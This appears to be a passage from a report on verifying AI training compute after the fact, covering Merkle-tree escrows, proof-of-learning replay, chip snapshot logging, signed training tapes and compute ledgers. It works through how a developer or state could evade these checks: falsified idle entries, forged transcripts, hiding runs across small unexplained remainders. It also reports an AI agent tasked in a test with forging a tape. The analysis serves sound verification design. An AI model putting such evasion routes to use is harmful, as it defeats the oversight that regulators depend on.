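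Logs fail fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal. In six of the fatal cases, a log issued a receipt but never added the entry. A security compromise was the root cause of only one of the 23 failures. Most of the others came from design or operating mistakes, and two came from cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

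A log run by the company Venafi also published conflicting top values, after an outage at Amazon's storage service on 28 February 2017 led it to restore old data. Topletz (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, explained the failure publicly two days later and said that no certificate data had been lost. In March 2025, an overloaded database left entries missing from one of DigiCert's logs, and Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, recommended retiring the log.

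Strict checks exposed these failures, but a failed check looks much the same whether fraud or a faulty memory chip caused it. A regulator that found a mismatch in 2031 would have to work out the cause years after the event. Depositing each top value in several independent logs would make this much easier, since the same accident is unlikely to affect all of them.

### The treaty escrow

Certificates are public, but a developer's job log is a trade secret, and a state's list of military sites is even more sensitive. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addressed this problem for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full declaration of sites and weapons at the start, but North Korea would have been handing over a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposed scheme, North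 Korea would write the full declaration but hand over only the top value of a Merkle tree, a number short enough to write on a piece of paper. It would then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

The tree covers the whole map. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the area from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with points one minute of arc apart, which gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. They number each point by its two coordinates and write each coordinate as nine binary digits. The 18 digits give a path through the tree, with one left or right turn per digit, so each point has exactly one leaf. Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to have about 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves would contain a statement that nothing is there.

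Those empty leaves let North Korea prove that a site is absent from the declaration. With an ordinary list, North Korea could show that a site is included, but it would have to reveal the entire list to show that one is missing. With the grid, the United States names the coordinates of a suspicious building and North Korea opens that one leaf. If the leaf contains a declared site, the two sides can schedule a later inspection. If it is empty, North Korea has to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

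Each leaf needs a secret random number to prevent guessing, as does a hashed file that holds a single compute figure. An inclusion proof discloses the hash of the neighbouring leaf. Without the random number, an American analyst could hash "nothing here" together with that leaf's coordinates and check whether the two hashes match. The inspectors contribute a second random number, which proves that North Korea made the declaration after receiving that number and didn't reuse an old declaration.

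The outer layer of each leaf gives a site's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea can reveal the outer layer to answer a challenge and keep the inner one hidden until just before an inspection.

Finally, North Korea could repeat the whole declaration at regular intervals. Each time, it would sign the new top value together with the hash of the previous signed declaration, which would bind it to the entire series.

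*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) adapts the idea for a state that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. The state publishes a hash for each of 200 silos that it claims are empty. Every six months, a randomness beacon or a public lottery picks an entry, and the state opens that silo so that commercial satellites can photograph it. If the state had 150 missiles in silos, at least 50 of the 200 entries would be false, and each draw would have at least a 25% chance of picking one. Over four draws, the chance of picking at least one false entry would be at least 68%.

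This version uses a list, so the state could record the same empty silo twice. Patton and Podvig therefore propose opening two random entries each time to check whether they are for the same silo. Philippe and colleagues' grid prevents this because each place has only one leaf.

### An escrow for data centres and compute reports

The map needs almost no changes to work for data centres. A one-minute grid over the contiguous United States has about 5.2 million points, so identifying each point takes 23 binary digits. Each leaf would state the number of AI chips at its point, even if it is zero. A rival state that suspected a hidden data centre could name its coordinates and receive 23 hashes in answer.

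For quarterly compute reports, the grid has to cover chips and time. Suppose our developer's 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. The developer creates one leaf for each server on each day of the quarter to record what the server did that day.

| | Treaty escrow | Quarterly compute report |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf for each | Point on the map | Server and day |
| Leaves in use | 151,200 | Up to 1,150,000 |
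| Path through the tree | 18 digits, 9 for each coordinate | 21 digits, 14 for the server and 7 for the day |
| Size of one proof | 18 hashes, 576 bytes | 21 hashes, 672 bytes |
| Outer layer | Type of site, coordinates, status | Building, type of use (training, customer traffic, idle) |
| Inner layer | Warheads, missiles, uranium, plutonium | Job, starting weights, number format, utilisation, operations |
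| Outside evidence | Satellite images, inspections | Power data, invoices, former staff |

The hashes need very little storage, since even a full tree of this depth has only 67 megabytes of them at its leaves. The inner layer needs its own random number because utilisation and number format have few plausible values and could otherwise be guessed.

At the end of each quarter, the regulator sends the developer a random number. The developer then builds the tree, signs the top value together with the hash of the previous quarter's signed report, and deposits the result. By the end of 2030, there would be 20 linked reports, starting from 2026. Even if the regulator had lost its copy of the 2026 values, it could use the latest report to detect that they had been replaced.

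The administrator in the earlier example, who changes 34,000 chips to 24,000 in the record of a 90-day run, would now have to alter 112,500 leaves, because the 10,000 missing chips fill 1,250 servers. The top values would then no longer match.

Suppose that in 2031 a former engineer tells the regulator about a secret run in October 2026. The regulator names some servers and days, and the developer has to open the leaves for them. It can't reply that the work appears elsewhere in its files.

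Without a tip, the regulator could choose leaves at random. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use a little over 5% of the year's chip-hours, or about 244,000 server-days. If the regulator opened 60 random leaves from 2026, it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those server-days.

Checking a false entry is only useful if the regulator can tell that it is false, which is harder in computing than in arms control. An inspector can visit a missile site years after its declaration and may still find the missiles. A server that spent 12 October 2026 training a model looks the same in 2031 as one that was idle that day. The regulator would have to compare the entry with other records or, where enough material survives, replay part of the training.

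The grid is also less secure because our developer draws up its own list of servers and could leave out an entire building, whereas North Korea can't remove a hill from the map. Someone else has to establish how many chips the developer had, which is part of compute accounting.

### Signed bills of materials for AI training

Researchers have started to apply hashes and signatures to AI training, though on a small scale. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that produces a signed "bill of materials" for each model trained on it. Software companies use such bills to list a program's components. The AI version lists the datasets, the starting model, the settings, the software environment and the results.

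In their system, a user uploads data, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model in an isolated environment and writes the record itself. It hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs both a description of the process and the bill. A verifier can later check the signatures with the platform's public key and confirm that a particular file is the one the platform recorded.

This depends on users not being able to run their own code, which they could use to falsify the record as it was being written. The platform currently supports only a few standard tasks in TensorFlow, a machine learning toolkit. Frontier developers write much of their own training software, so that restriction alone prevents them from using the platform.

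Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on one computer with a single GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card. Training took between 13 seconds and about four minutes, while producing the bill took roughly 0.4 seconds however long the job ran. This added less than 0.2% to the running time of the longest job. This suggests that making records need not slow training down, but a 90-day run on 24,000 chips poses problems that a run on one graphics card doesn't, such as failed machines, restarts and settings changed partway through.

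The paper reports that the platform reliably detects changes to the files. It also reports that an attacker could defeat the platform by breaking out of the isolated environment or stealing the signing key, and that the platform does not detect poisoned data if the files are in the right format.

The prototype's biggest gap for a verifier in 2031 is that it doesn't deposit its bills in a transparency log. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave this for future work. Until it does, whoever holds the platform's key could back-date a bill. They also describe another system, Atlas, which writes training steps to a transparency log and relies on special Intel processors to protect the process. This makes Atlas harder to cheat but ties it to particular hardware.

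### False records and the value of fixing them early

Like a single hash, trees and logs can't show whether a record was true or complete when its author fixed it. If our developer writes "idle" in all 244,000 leaves that belong to a secret run, the tree is still valid and every proof succeeds.

Even so, a lie that the developer has to record in January 2027 is much harder to maintain than one it can invent in 2031. Suppose the electricity company's data show that one building drew full power for three weeks in October 2026. A developer with no fixed record can wait until the regulator produces the data and then explain that customer traffic was heavy that month, but the data would contradict a developer that had already written "idle" for those weeks. To be safe, that developer would have had to predict in January 2027 which power readings, invoices, emails and witnesses might turn up over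 the next four years, and make its false entries agree with all of them.

Fixing records early also captures them before anyone has a reason to lie. A developer may have no reason to misreport a run in 2026 but gain one in 2029 if a new law counts the run's compute towards a later model. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) similarly suggests that states fix their warhead inventories now and keep them secret, so that they can demonstrate the history of individual warheads if a treaty later requires it.

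The advantage disappears if the developer can commit to several accounts of the same year. It could deposit ten top values in January 2027, each for a different account, and in 2031 open whichever one best fits the evidence. To prevent this, the rules have to allow each developer only one signed deposit per quarter, linked to the previous one, in a public log. If the developer finds in March 2027 that it recorded the wrong utilisation by mistake, it should add a dated correction and leave the original in place, so that the regulator can see both figures and when each one arrived.

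## Can a training run be checked from the records it leaves?

If our developer deposited a false account of a training run in January 2027, the hashes won't expose it. Repeating parts of the training might, because training is a calculation. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and change it slightly. Anyone who starts from the same weights and uses the same code, settings and data should get almost the same result.

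To make a training run checkable, the developer has to keep a training transcript: the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, the code, and snapshots of the weights. The stretch of training between two consecutive snapshots is a segment. If the developer divides its largest declared run into 1,000 equal segments, each covers 24.6 billion tokens and, for a model with 500 billion parameters, takes about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If every segment is genuine and starts where the previous one ended, the whole run took about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the developer's figure of 40% utilisation.

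### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data in each batch and a hash of those data. It then encrypts and signs the record, and can publish it with a time-stamp. The hashes stop the trainer from substituting other data later, so the data can stay private until someone asks for a check, even if that is years after training.

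The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the declared distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record, so if our developer builds a model in 2031 on its 2026 weights, the verifier would need the transcripts of both training runs. The verifier then loads a snapshot, repeats the training steps that follow it, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

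Jia and colleagues save computation by replaying only the segments in which the weights changed most, where they expect errors in a faked record to be easiest to see. Other researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could produce records that passed early versions of the check with less computation than honest training requires.

### Shavit's scheme

A transcript does not show which chips did the work, or what else those chips did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to link transcripts to chips, so that a government can check whether anyone has broken a rule on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

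The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's own storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of the model. The chip either keeps a hash of the copy in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

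Inspectors then examine a random sample of the developer's chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. They only need to find one chip that logged a snapshot during the forbidden run. If the chance that a single random chip is such a chip is q, the chance of finding at least one among k chips is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Shavit calculates q as the share of the developer's chips that the run needed, multiplied by the chance that a chip logged a snapshot in the period. Suppose our developer secretly trained a fifth model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the limit. Only snapshots from the second 10^26 FLOP would show a violation, because before then the developer could still have stopped at the limit. Under Shavit's assumptions, that second half would occupy at least 3,200 H100s for a year, or 3.2% of the developer's 100,000 chips.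 With monthly inspections, each of those chips has a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot, so q is about 3%. Inspectors would then need to examine about 75 chips over the year for a 90% chance of finding a snapshot that shows the violation.

Smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch any run of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

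For each hash the inspectors find, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to weights with that hash. The weights are millions of numbers that depend on the data, the settings and the random seed, so Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very hard to construct a false transcript that leads to the same ones. The verifier tests the transcript by rerunning chosen segments of the training.

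The verifier can check a training transcript without receiving the developer's data. The developer first submits only hashes of the transcript, then loads the transcript into a small offline cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs the replay and reports whether the transcript passed. It can also check whether the run followed the rules, for example by adding up its compute.

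### What the scheme still needs

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them include a cryptographic proof of training, so they depend partly on whether such schemes can work. In 2023, Shavit presented one such scheme as a set of open problems, and the most important remain unsolved.

The chips need firmware that logs snapshots and that the owner can't replace. Shavit notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. This seems not to have changed much, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that sophisticated on-chip verification is still a few years away. The verifier also needs a directory of who owns which chips, and both sides need a cluster they trust.

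The firmware would also have to distinguish training from climate modelling and other scientific work that runs on the same chips, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to do this. Until there is one, some chips have to be exempt, and the scheme can rule out forbidden runs only on the monitored chips.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the test must reject false transcripts. Jia and colleagues designed theirs to stop people from claiming a model they hadn't trained. A developer hiding a violation has already trained the model, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the original run. Shavit suggests that developers log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This works for a fixed set of texts, but not for reinforcement learning in which the model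 generates its training data during training. In November 2026, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues still listed defending against forgers who specifically target replay as future work.

Shavit's scheme was meant to detect runs from the past few months, so it would need some changes for a check in 2031. By then, our developer will have scrapped its 2026 chips, along with any hashes stored on them and any signs of tampering. The hashes would survive if each one were sent to an outside server. But inspectors would have to physically examine the chips before they were scrapped, and someone would have to keep the inspectors' reports as records.

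### Why replay is never exact

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. AI chips split large sums into many parts and don't always combine them in the same order. Each training step builds on the last, so the results of two honest repetitions of the same run slowly diverge.

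One remedy is to replay short segments, which leave less time for drift. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent replay scheme, also saves any optimiser state needed to resume training, usually the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. A second device then repeats the segment with all the same inputs.

The verifier also has to allow for some error. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by the distance the weights moved in the segment, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the error is as large as that distance. Its verifier trains its own model, replays parts of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds.

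This worked well for two of the three kinds of small network tested. For the third, an image classifier, the chips' calculations varied more and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because the error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. A verifier in 2031 may have the further problem of replaying the run on a newer kind of chip.

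### How many segments to replay

The formula for sampling chips also works for segments, with q as the share of segments that are false. If 1% of segments are false and the verifier replays 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 10% are false, the verifier needs to replay only 29 for the same chance.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, using runs that were partly fake, meaning the trainer had never computed part of the training. With ten replayed segments, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs will escape detection when 10% of the run is fake, and at most 3% when 30% is fake. The actual figures were 31–49% and 2–4%, depending on the network. They also tried to detect the fake runs from training statistics, without replay, and did little better than chance.

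The verifier must choose the segments unpredictably, and only after the developer has fixed the whole transcript. It should also check that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the final segment ends with the model in question, which it can do by comparing hashes alone.

The 95% figure applies only if the false segments make up 1% of the total. If the developer broke a rule in a single segment, for example by training briefly on forbidden data, the verifier will catch it only if the sample includes that segment. One false segment could also hide a long stretch of undeclared training between its two snapshots. The weights would probably have changed unusually far between those snapshots, so the verifier should replay the segments with the largest weight changes as well as a random sample. Shavit's chip logs would also help, because the hashes logged during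 the undeclared training would match nothing in the transcript.

### Which snapshots can the developer delete?

The number of segments also determines how much replay costs. Replaying 300 segments means repeating 1% of a run divided into 30,000 segments, but 30% of a run divided into 1,000. For a frontier model, repeating 30% of the run could cost tens of millions of dollars. Shorter segments therefore make replay cheaper but require more snapshots.

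With a common type of optimiser, a full snapshot needs about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for two running averages. Some training software saves more. At 14 bytes, each snapshot of a model with one trillion parameters takes up 14 terabytes, and 1,000 snapshots take up 14 petabytes. Storing them for ten years would cost about $1.7 million at the archive price of $1 per terabyte per month assumed earlier. Thirty thousand snapshots would take up 420 petabytes and cost about $50 million over the same period.

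The training data take up much less space than the snapshots. At four bytes per token, 24.6 trillion tokens take up about 98 terabytes, the same as seven snapshots. The developer can therefore save the most storage by keeping fewer snapshots, but each way of doing so weakens the check.

| What the developer keeps | Storage | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full snapshots | 14 PB | Nothing |
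| Every tenth snapshot | 1.4 PB | Short replays; each segment is ten times as long, with more drift |
| 1,000 snapshots of the 16-bit weights only | 2 PB | Accurate replay, which needs the optimiser state |
| Both ends of 30 random segments | 0.84 PB | The choice of other segments later |
| Hashes only | 32 kilobytes | All replay, unless a copy of the snapshots turns up |

Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing the segments during the run. After each pass through the data, the trainer deposits the top value of a Merkle tree of its snapshots, the verifier draws some segments, and the trainer deletes the snapshots for the rest. In their tests, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But they note that their formula holds only if the trainer can't see the draws before it has fixed the whole run. The safe version is therefore to keep every snapshot until training ends, then draw the segments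 and delete the other snapshots. Even then, a verifier who receives a tip in 2031 about a particular week of 2026 might find that the snapshots from that week had been deleted.

Snapshots without optimiser state can still support a statistical check, often called proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 to test a model against the data its developer declares. According to Liu and Sharma, who compare their own system with it, the check works because a language model fits data unusually well for a time after training on it. A verifier can use this to test whether the model was trained on the declared data in roughly the declared order. The check takes much less computation than replay, but it does not reliably detect undeclared data, which is what a developer breaking a rule would most want to hide.

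### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid storing thousands of snapshots by replaying parts of the run during training. Their software works alongside the training program and adds a record of every update to a signed, append-only file called a tape. They want to make machine learning research more trustworthy and have built a public leaderboard for certified training runs.

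The tape is a hash chain that begins with hashes of the starting weights and the training code, along with a random number used only for that run. The software signs each record with a new key, which it derives from the previous key by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. Someone who steals the current key therefore can't use it to re-sign earlier records.

For each update, the software records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It hashes these records together, calculates a number from the hash, and uses the number to decide whether to replay the update. To replay an update, it restores the earlier state, repeats the calculation and compares the results. In the main tests, it replayed about 1% of updates. The trainer has to commit to the result before the number exists, so it can't cheat only on the updates that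 won't be checked.

Recording every weight at every update would be far too slow, so the fingerprint uses a projection. The software multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix of random numbers, then hashes the result. This might reduce a row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that, with exact arithmetic, changing anywhere from 1 to 20 weights in the row always changes those 20 numbers. The verifier can later apply the same projection to a finished model to check that it matches the tape.

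The tape also lets a verifier check whether the trainer used a particular text. The software hashes every sequence of tokens of a certain length in each batch, and the verifier searches for the hashes of that text. An inclusion query checks that the text was in the training data, and an exclusion query checks that it wasn't. Exclusion is normally very hard to prove, but the tape covers every update, and the fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation of a forbidden document.

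Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They replaced, added and removed training data, and the detection rates closely matched their predictions. If each false update has a 1% chance of being replayed, 300 false updates again give a 95% chance of detection, but ten give a chance of less than 10%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for the amounts of data that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model.

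The reference run trained a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two H100s, with an overhead of at most 19% in training time and 11% in memory. At the same overhead, our developer's 90-day run would take up to 107 days. Nobody yet knows whether that overhead would hold for a model about 250 times larger on 24,000 chips.

A verifier in 2031 can use just the tape and the final model to check the signatures, the links between records and the choice of updates to replay. It doesn't need AI chips or 14 petabytes of snapshots. But it can't repeat the replays, so it has to trust that the software carried them out correctly in 2026.

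### Could a state forge the tape?

Liu and Sharma prove that honest training always produces a valid tape, and that a trainer who makes more false updates is less likely to escape detection. The second proof assumes that the hashes and signatures are secure, that the trainer can't predict or rerun the random checks, and that the software writing the tape is genuine.

Even with those assumptions, the proof is weaker than the test results suggest. If someone designs a change to the weights that the projection doesn't show, the guaranteed chance of detecting it in one update is 1% multiplied by the share of weights changed. For 21 weights out of two billion, that is practically zero. The evidence that such changes are hard to make comes mainly from experiments on a model with 100 million parameters. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the model's behaviour without altering its fingerprint, and the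 fingerprint detected every altered model they report.

The assumption about the software is the more serious problem. A cryptographic system called a zkVM could prove that the software ran correctly. For speed, Liu and Sharma instead hide the signing program inside deliberately obscure code, and assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption and don't claim that the program is completely secure. They have not commissioned a full professional security audit. In their main test, they asked an AI agent to forge a tape, and the agent had not succeeded after eight hours.

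This may be enough for a research leaderboard, where the reward for cheating is small. It seems unlikely to hold against a state, which would own the machines and could assign a team of specialists to take the program apart for years. Shavit assumes that hardware protections can also fail when the owner has unlimited access to a chip, so that scheme adds physical inspections. Tampering with obscure software would leave no physical evidence for an inspector to find.

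A verifier can at least limit when a forgery is possible. Liu and Sharma's software can send the tape to an outside server while writing it. If a regulator receives the tape throughout 2026, a state would have to break the software before or during the run to forge the record. A zkVM would be a stronger defence, but the reported overheads are for the version with hidden code. For now, a treaty would need this kind of tape, chip inspections and some stored snapshots, so that a state would have to defeat all three.

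### What a successful replay leaves open

Replay can check only the runs that the developer logged. Ruling out a secret fifth run still requires accounting for the developer's compute, including any chips in undeclared clusters.

Replay also takes the training data as given. The transcript of the main run does not record any compute the developer used to generate private synthetic data, so a verifier who follows the European Commission's counting rule needs separate records of it.

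A successful replay also doesn't mean that the training was safe. A run that trains a model to write malicious software replays just as well as any other. Shavit proposes using the trusted cluster to search the data for forbidden material and to run agreed tests on the finished model, but the value of these checks depends on how good the tests are. A verifier in 2031 may have better tests than anyone had in 2026, which is a good reason for the developer to keep the final snapshot even if it deletes all the others.

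## Can a compute report be shown to leave nothing out?

Our developer's four declared runs could all pass replay while a fifth ran in the next building. To rule out the fifth, the verifier needs compute accounting, which works like a financial ledger but tracks chip-hours instead of money:

chips owned or rented × hours = explained workloads + idle time + unexplained remainder

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to account for the use of known data centres and establish that nobody is hiding other data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. A company's ledger covers only the known chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that outsiders can verify, today or in the near future, the amount of compute and how a company divides it between training and running finished models.

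For our developer's 100,000 H100s, the 2026 ledger might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Independent figures to compare |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, all year | 876 | Manufacturer's sales, rental contracts |
| Four declared training runs | 140 | Power data, replayed segments |
| Experiments and data generation | 332 | Power data, traffic between servers |
| Serving customers | 220 | Customers' bills, traffic in and out of the building |
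| Safeguards and evaluations | 70 | Outside evaluators' reports |
| Idle time | 61 | Power data, repair invoices |
| Unexplained remainder | 53 | None |

The remainder is 6% of the total, which is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 60% utilisation (47 million chip-hours) but not at 40% (70 million). The verifier should assume the higher utilisation, because a developer that plans to hide a run can first tune its software to reach it.

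### Checking the entries against outside figures

A dishonest developer would try to keep its secret run out of the remainder by listing it as something else, and idle time is an obvious choice. But idle chips use less electricity. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts when busy and 30% of that when idle. If the developer listed 47 million chip-hours of secret training as idle time, its chips would have used about 43 gigawatt-hours more than the ledger implies. That difference is about 4% of the electricity for all 100,000 chips, so it could go unnoticed in an annual bill for the whole company. Monthly readings for each building would make the excess much easier to see.

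Power data are less useful if the developer lists the run as customer traffic, since chips that serve customers can also draw a lot of power. The verifier can instead check the ledger against customers' bills. A model with 500 billion parameters needs roughly 10^12 FLOP to process one token, so an H100 at an assumed 20% utilisation handles about 710,000 tokens an hour. The 220 million chip-hours in the ledger should then have served about 157 trillion tokens. If customers paid for only 100 trillion, about 80 million chip-hours are unexplained. The gap may be innocent, because the same bills would fit the ledger if utilisation had been 13%.

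Records of network traffic, both between chips and out of the building, could help a verifier check whether a group of servers was used as reported in the ledger. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers also send out a steady stream of answers.

The developer could also understate the total. If it rented another 20,000 chips for half the year and left them out, 88 million chip-hours would be missing, which is more than the remainder. Rented chips can also be left out by accident if the cloud company omits them because a customer was using them and the customer omits them because it doesn't own them. A verifier who sees both ledgers can check that each chip-hour appears exactly once.

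Even a perfect count of chip-hours can miss operations inside a declared job. If the chips in the 90-day run reached 55% utilisation instead of the declared 40%, they would have performed another 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ledger would look the same. To catch this, the verifier has to know the highest utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list calculating this maximum, and the power use that should go with it, among the open research problems.

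The choice of counting rule can also affect safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for standards that are hard to game but don't discourage developers from managing risks. If safety tests counted towards a limit on training compute, for example, a developer near the limit would have a reason to run fewer of them. A ledger can postpone the decision about what to count, because the developer records every chip-hour first and the regulator applies its counting rule afterwards.

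### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed turning this kind of ledger into a regular public report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should report how they divide their compute and have third-party auditors check the reports. Lifland sees this as a first step towards slowing AI development, and rates his confidence in the argument as medium. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company could produce such reports.

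The company would first log every workload in a database. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window, along with details that depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Who is responsible | What it used | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript unless the data are never stored | Whether the work feeds into training |
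| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript unless the data are never stored | Whether the work feeds into training, and research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript if the company may store the input | The workloads it monitors |

The links let an auditor follow a chain of work. If an employee asks an AI agent to improve a training method and the agent starts 50 experiments, the auditor can trace all 50 back to the request. But the research entries have no separate field for the model, so a verifier checking whether one model had passed 10^26 FLOP would have to work out from the code which weights each job started from.

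The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and publish the conversion ratios. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s but the company counts it as two, the total leaves out a fifth of that chip's work.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, generating or filtering data, experimenting with better algorithms, and using models internally for any of these purposes. Work that makes a model both safer and more capable also counts. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work classified as non-capabilities.

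Finally, the company would estimate its idle compute, including spare machines, downtime and new racks it hasn't started using. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so the total for capabilities is 66%.

The company might publish these shares every two weeks, with the methods behind them, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If misclassified capabilities projects used 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one, but someone would still have to recognise it from the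 company's own description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements can be punished. They suggest starting with the risk frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real liability. Executives who could face penalties would have a strong reason to check the numbers internally before signing.

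A verifier in 2031 could not recalculate a published share of 64% without the underlying entries. The company could deposit a hash of the whole database with each disclosure. Then it could not reclassify its old jobs unnoticed if a new law made some category more sensitive.

### What an auditor could miss

Lifland has the auditor check both correctness and completeness. Correctness means that the compute the auditor can see is divided as the company claims, and completeness means that the company has no compute the auditor can't see. Without the completeness check, a company could describe 90% of its chips accurately and do forbidden work on the rest.

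Dean and Larsen are most worried about two loopholes that companies could exploit without an outright lie. A company could move work to compute outside its own ledger, or classify capabilities work under another category. They recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company has done neither, so that a company could conceal these practices only by making a false statement. They also warn that executives could deceive the auditor, or that a group of employees could deceive the executives.

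They think the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result. The error concerns the reported division of compute, so the 6% is probably the share of a company's compute that could be in the wrong category or missing from the report.

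On the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. One policy they consider would cap capabilities work at 15% of compute. If the error is 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That might be tolerable for a policy meant to slow the whole industry. An error matters more for a limit on single training runs, because one violation breaks the limit.

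### How much training fits into 6%?

The same percentage hides very different amounts of training, depending on how many chips a company has. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips with 6% of their time unexplained could perform:

10,000 × 0.06 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

| Chips | FLOP hidden in 6% each month | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
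|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^23 | About 13 years |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10^24 | About 16 months |
| 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^25 | Less than 2 months |

An error of 6% is therefore small enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a small company but useless at the largest ones. To rule out a single run of that size over a year, a company with a million chips would have to explain more than 99.2% of its chip-hours. Limiting unexplained compute in FLOP would make more sense in an agreement than limiting it as a percentage.

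Frequent reporting doesn't solve this, because a developer can save a snapshot of a hidden training run at the end of one fortnight and resume from it in the next. With a million chips, 6% of a fortnight's compute is 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. After four fortnights, the hidden run would have reached 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although the remainder in each report was too small for a violation.

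The verifier therefore has to carry each remainder forward and add it to the next. This applies to annual reports too, because our developer, with 100,000 chips, would need about 16 months to reach the limit in this way. The verifier can never drop an old remainder, because a developer can build on secretly trained weights years later.

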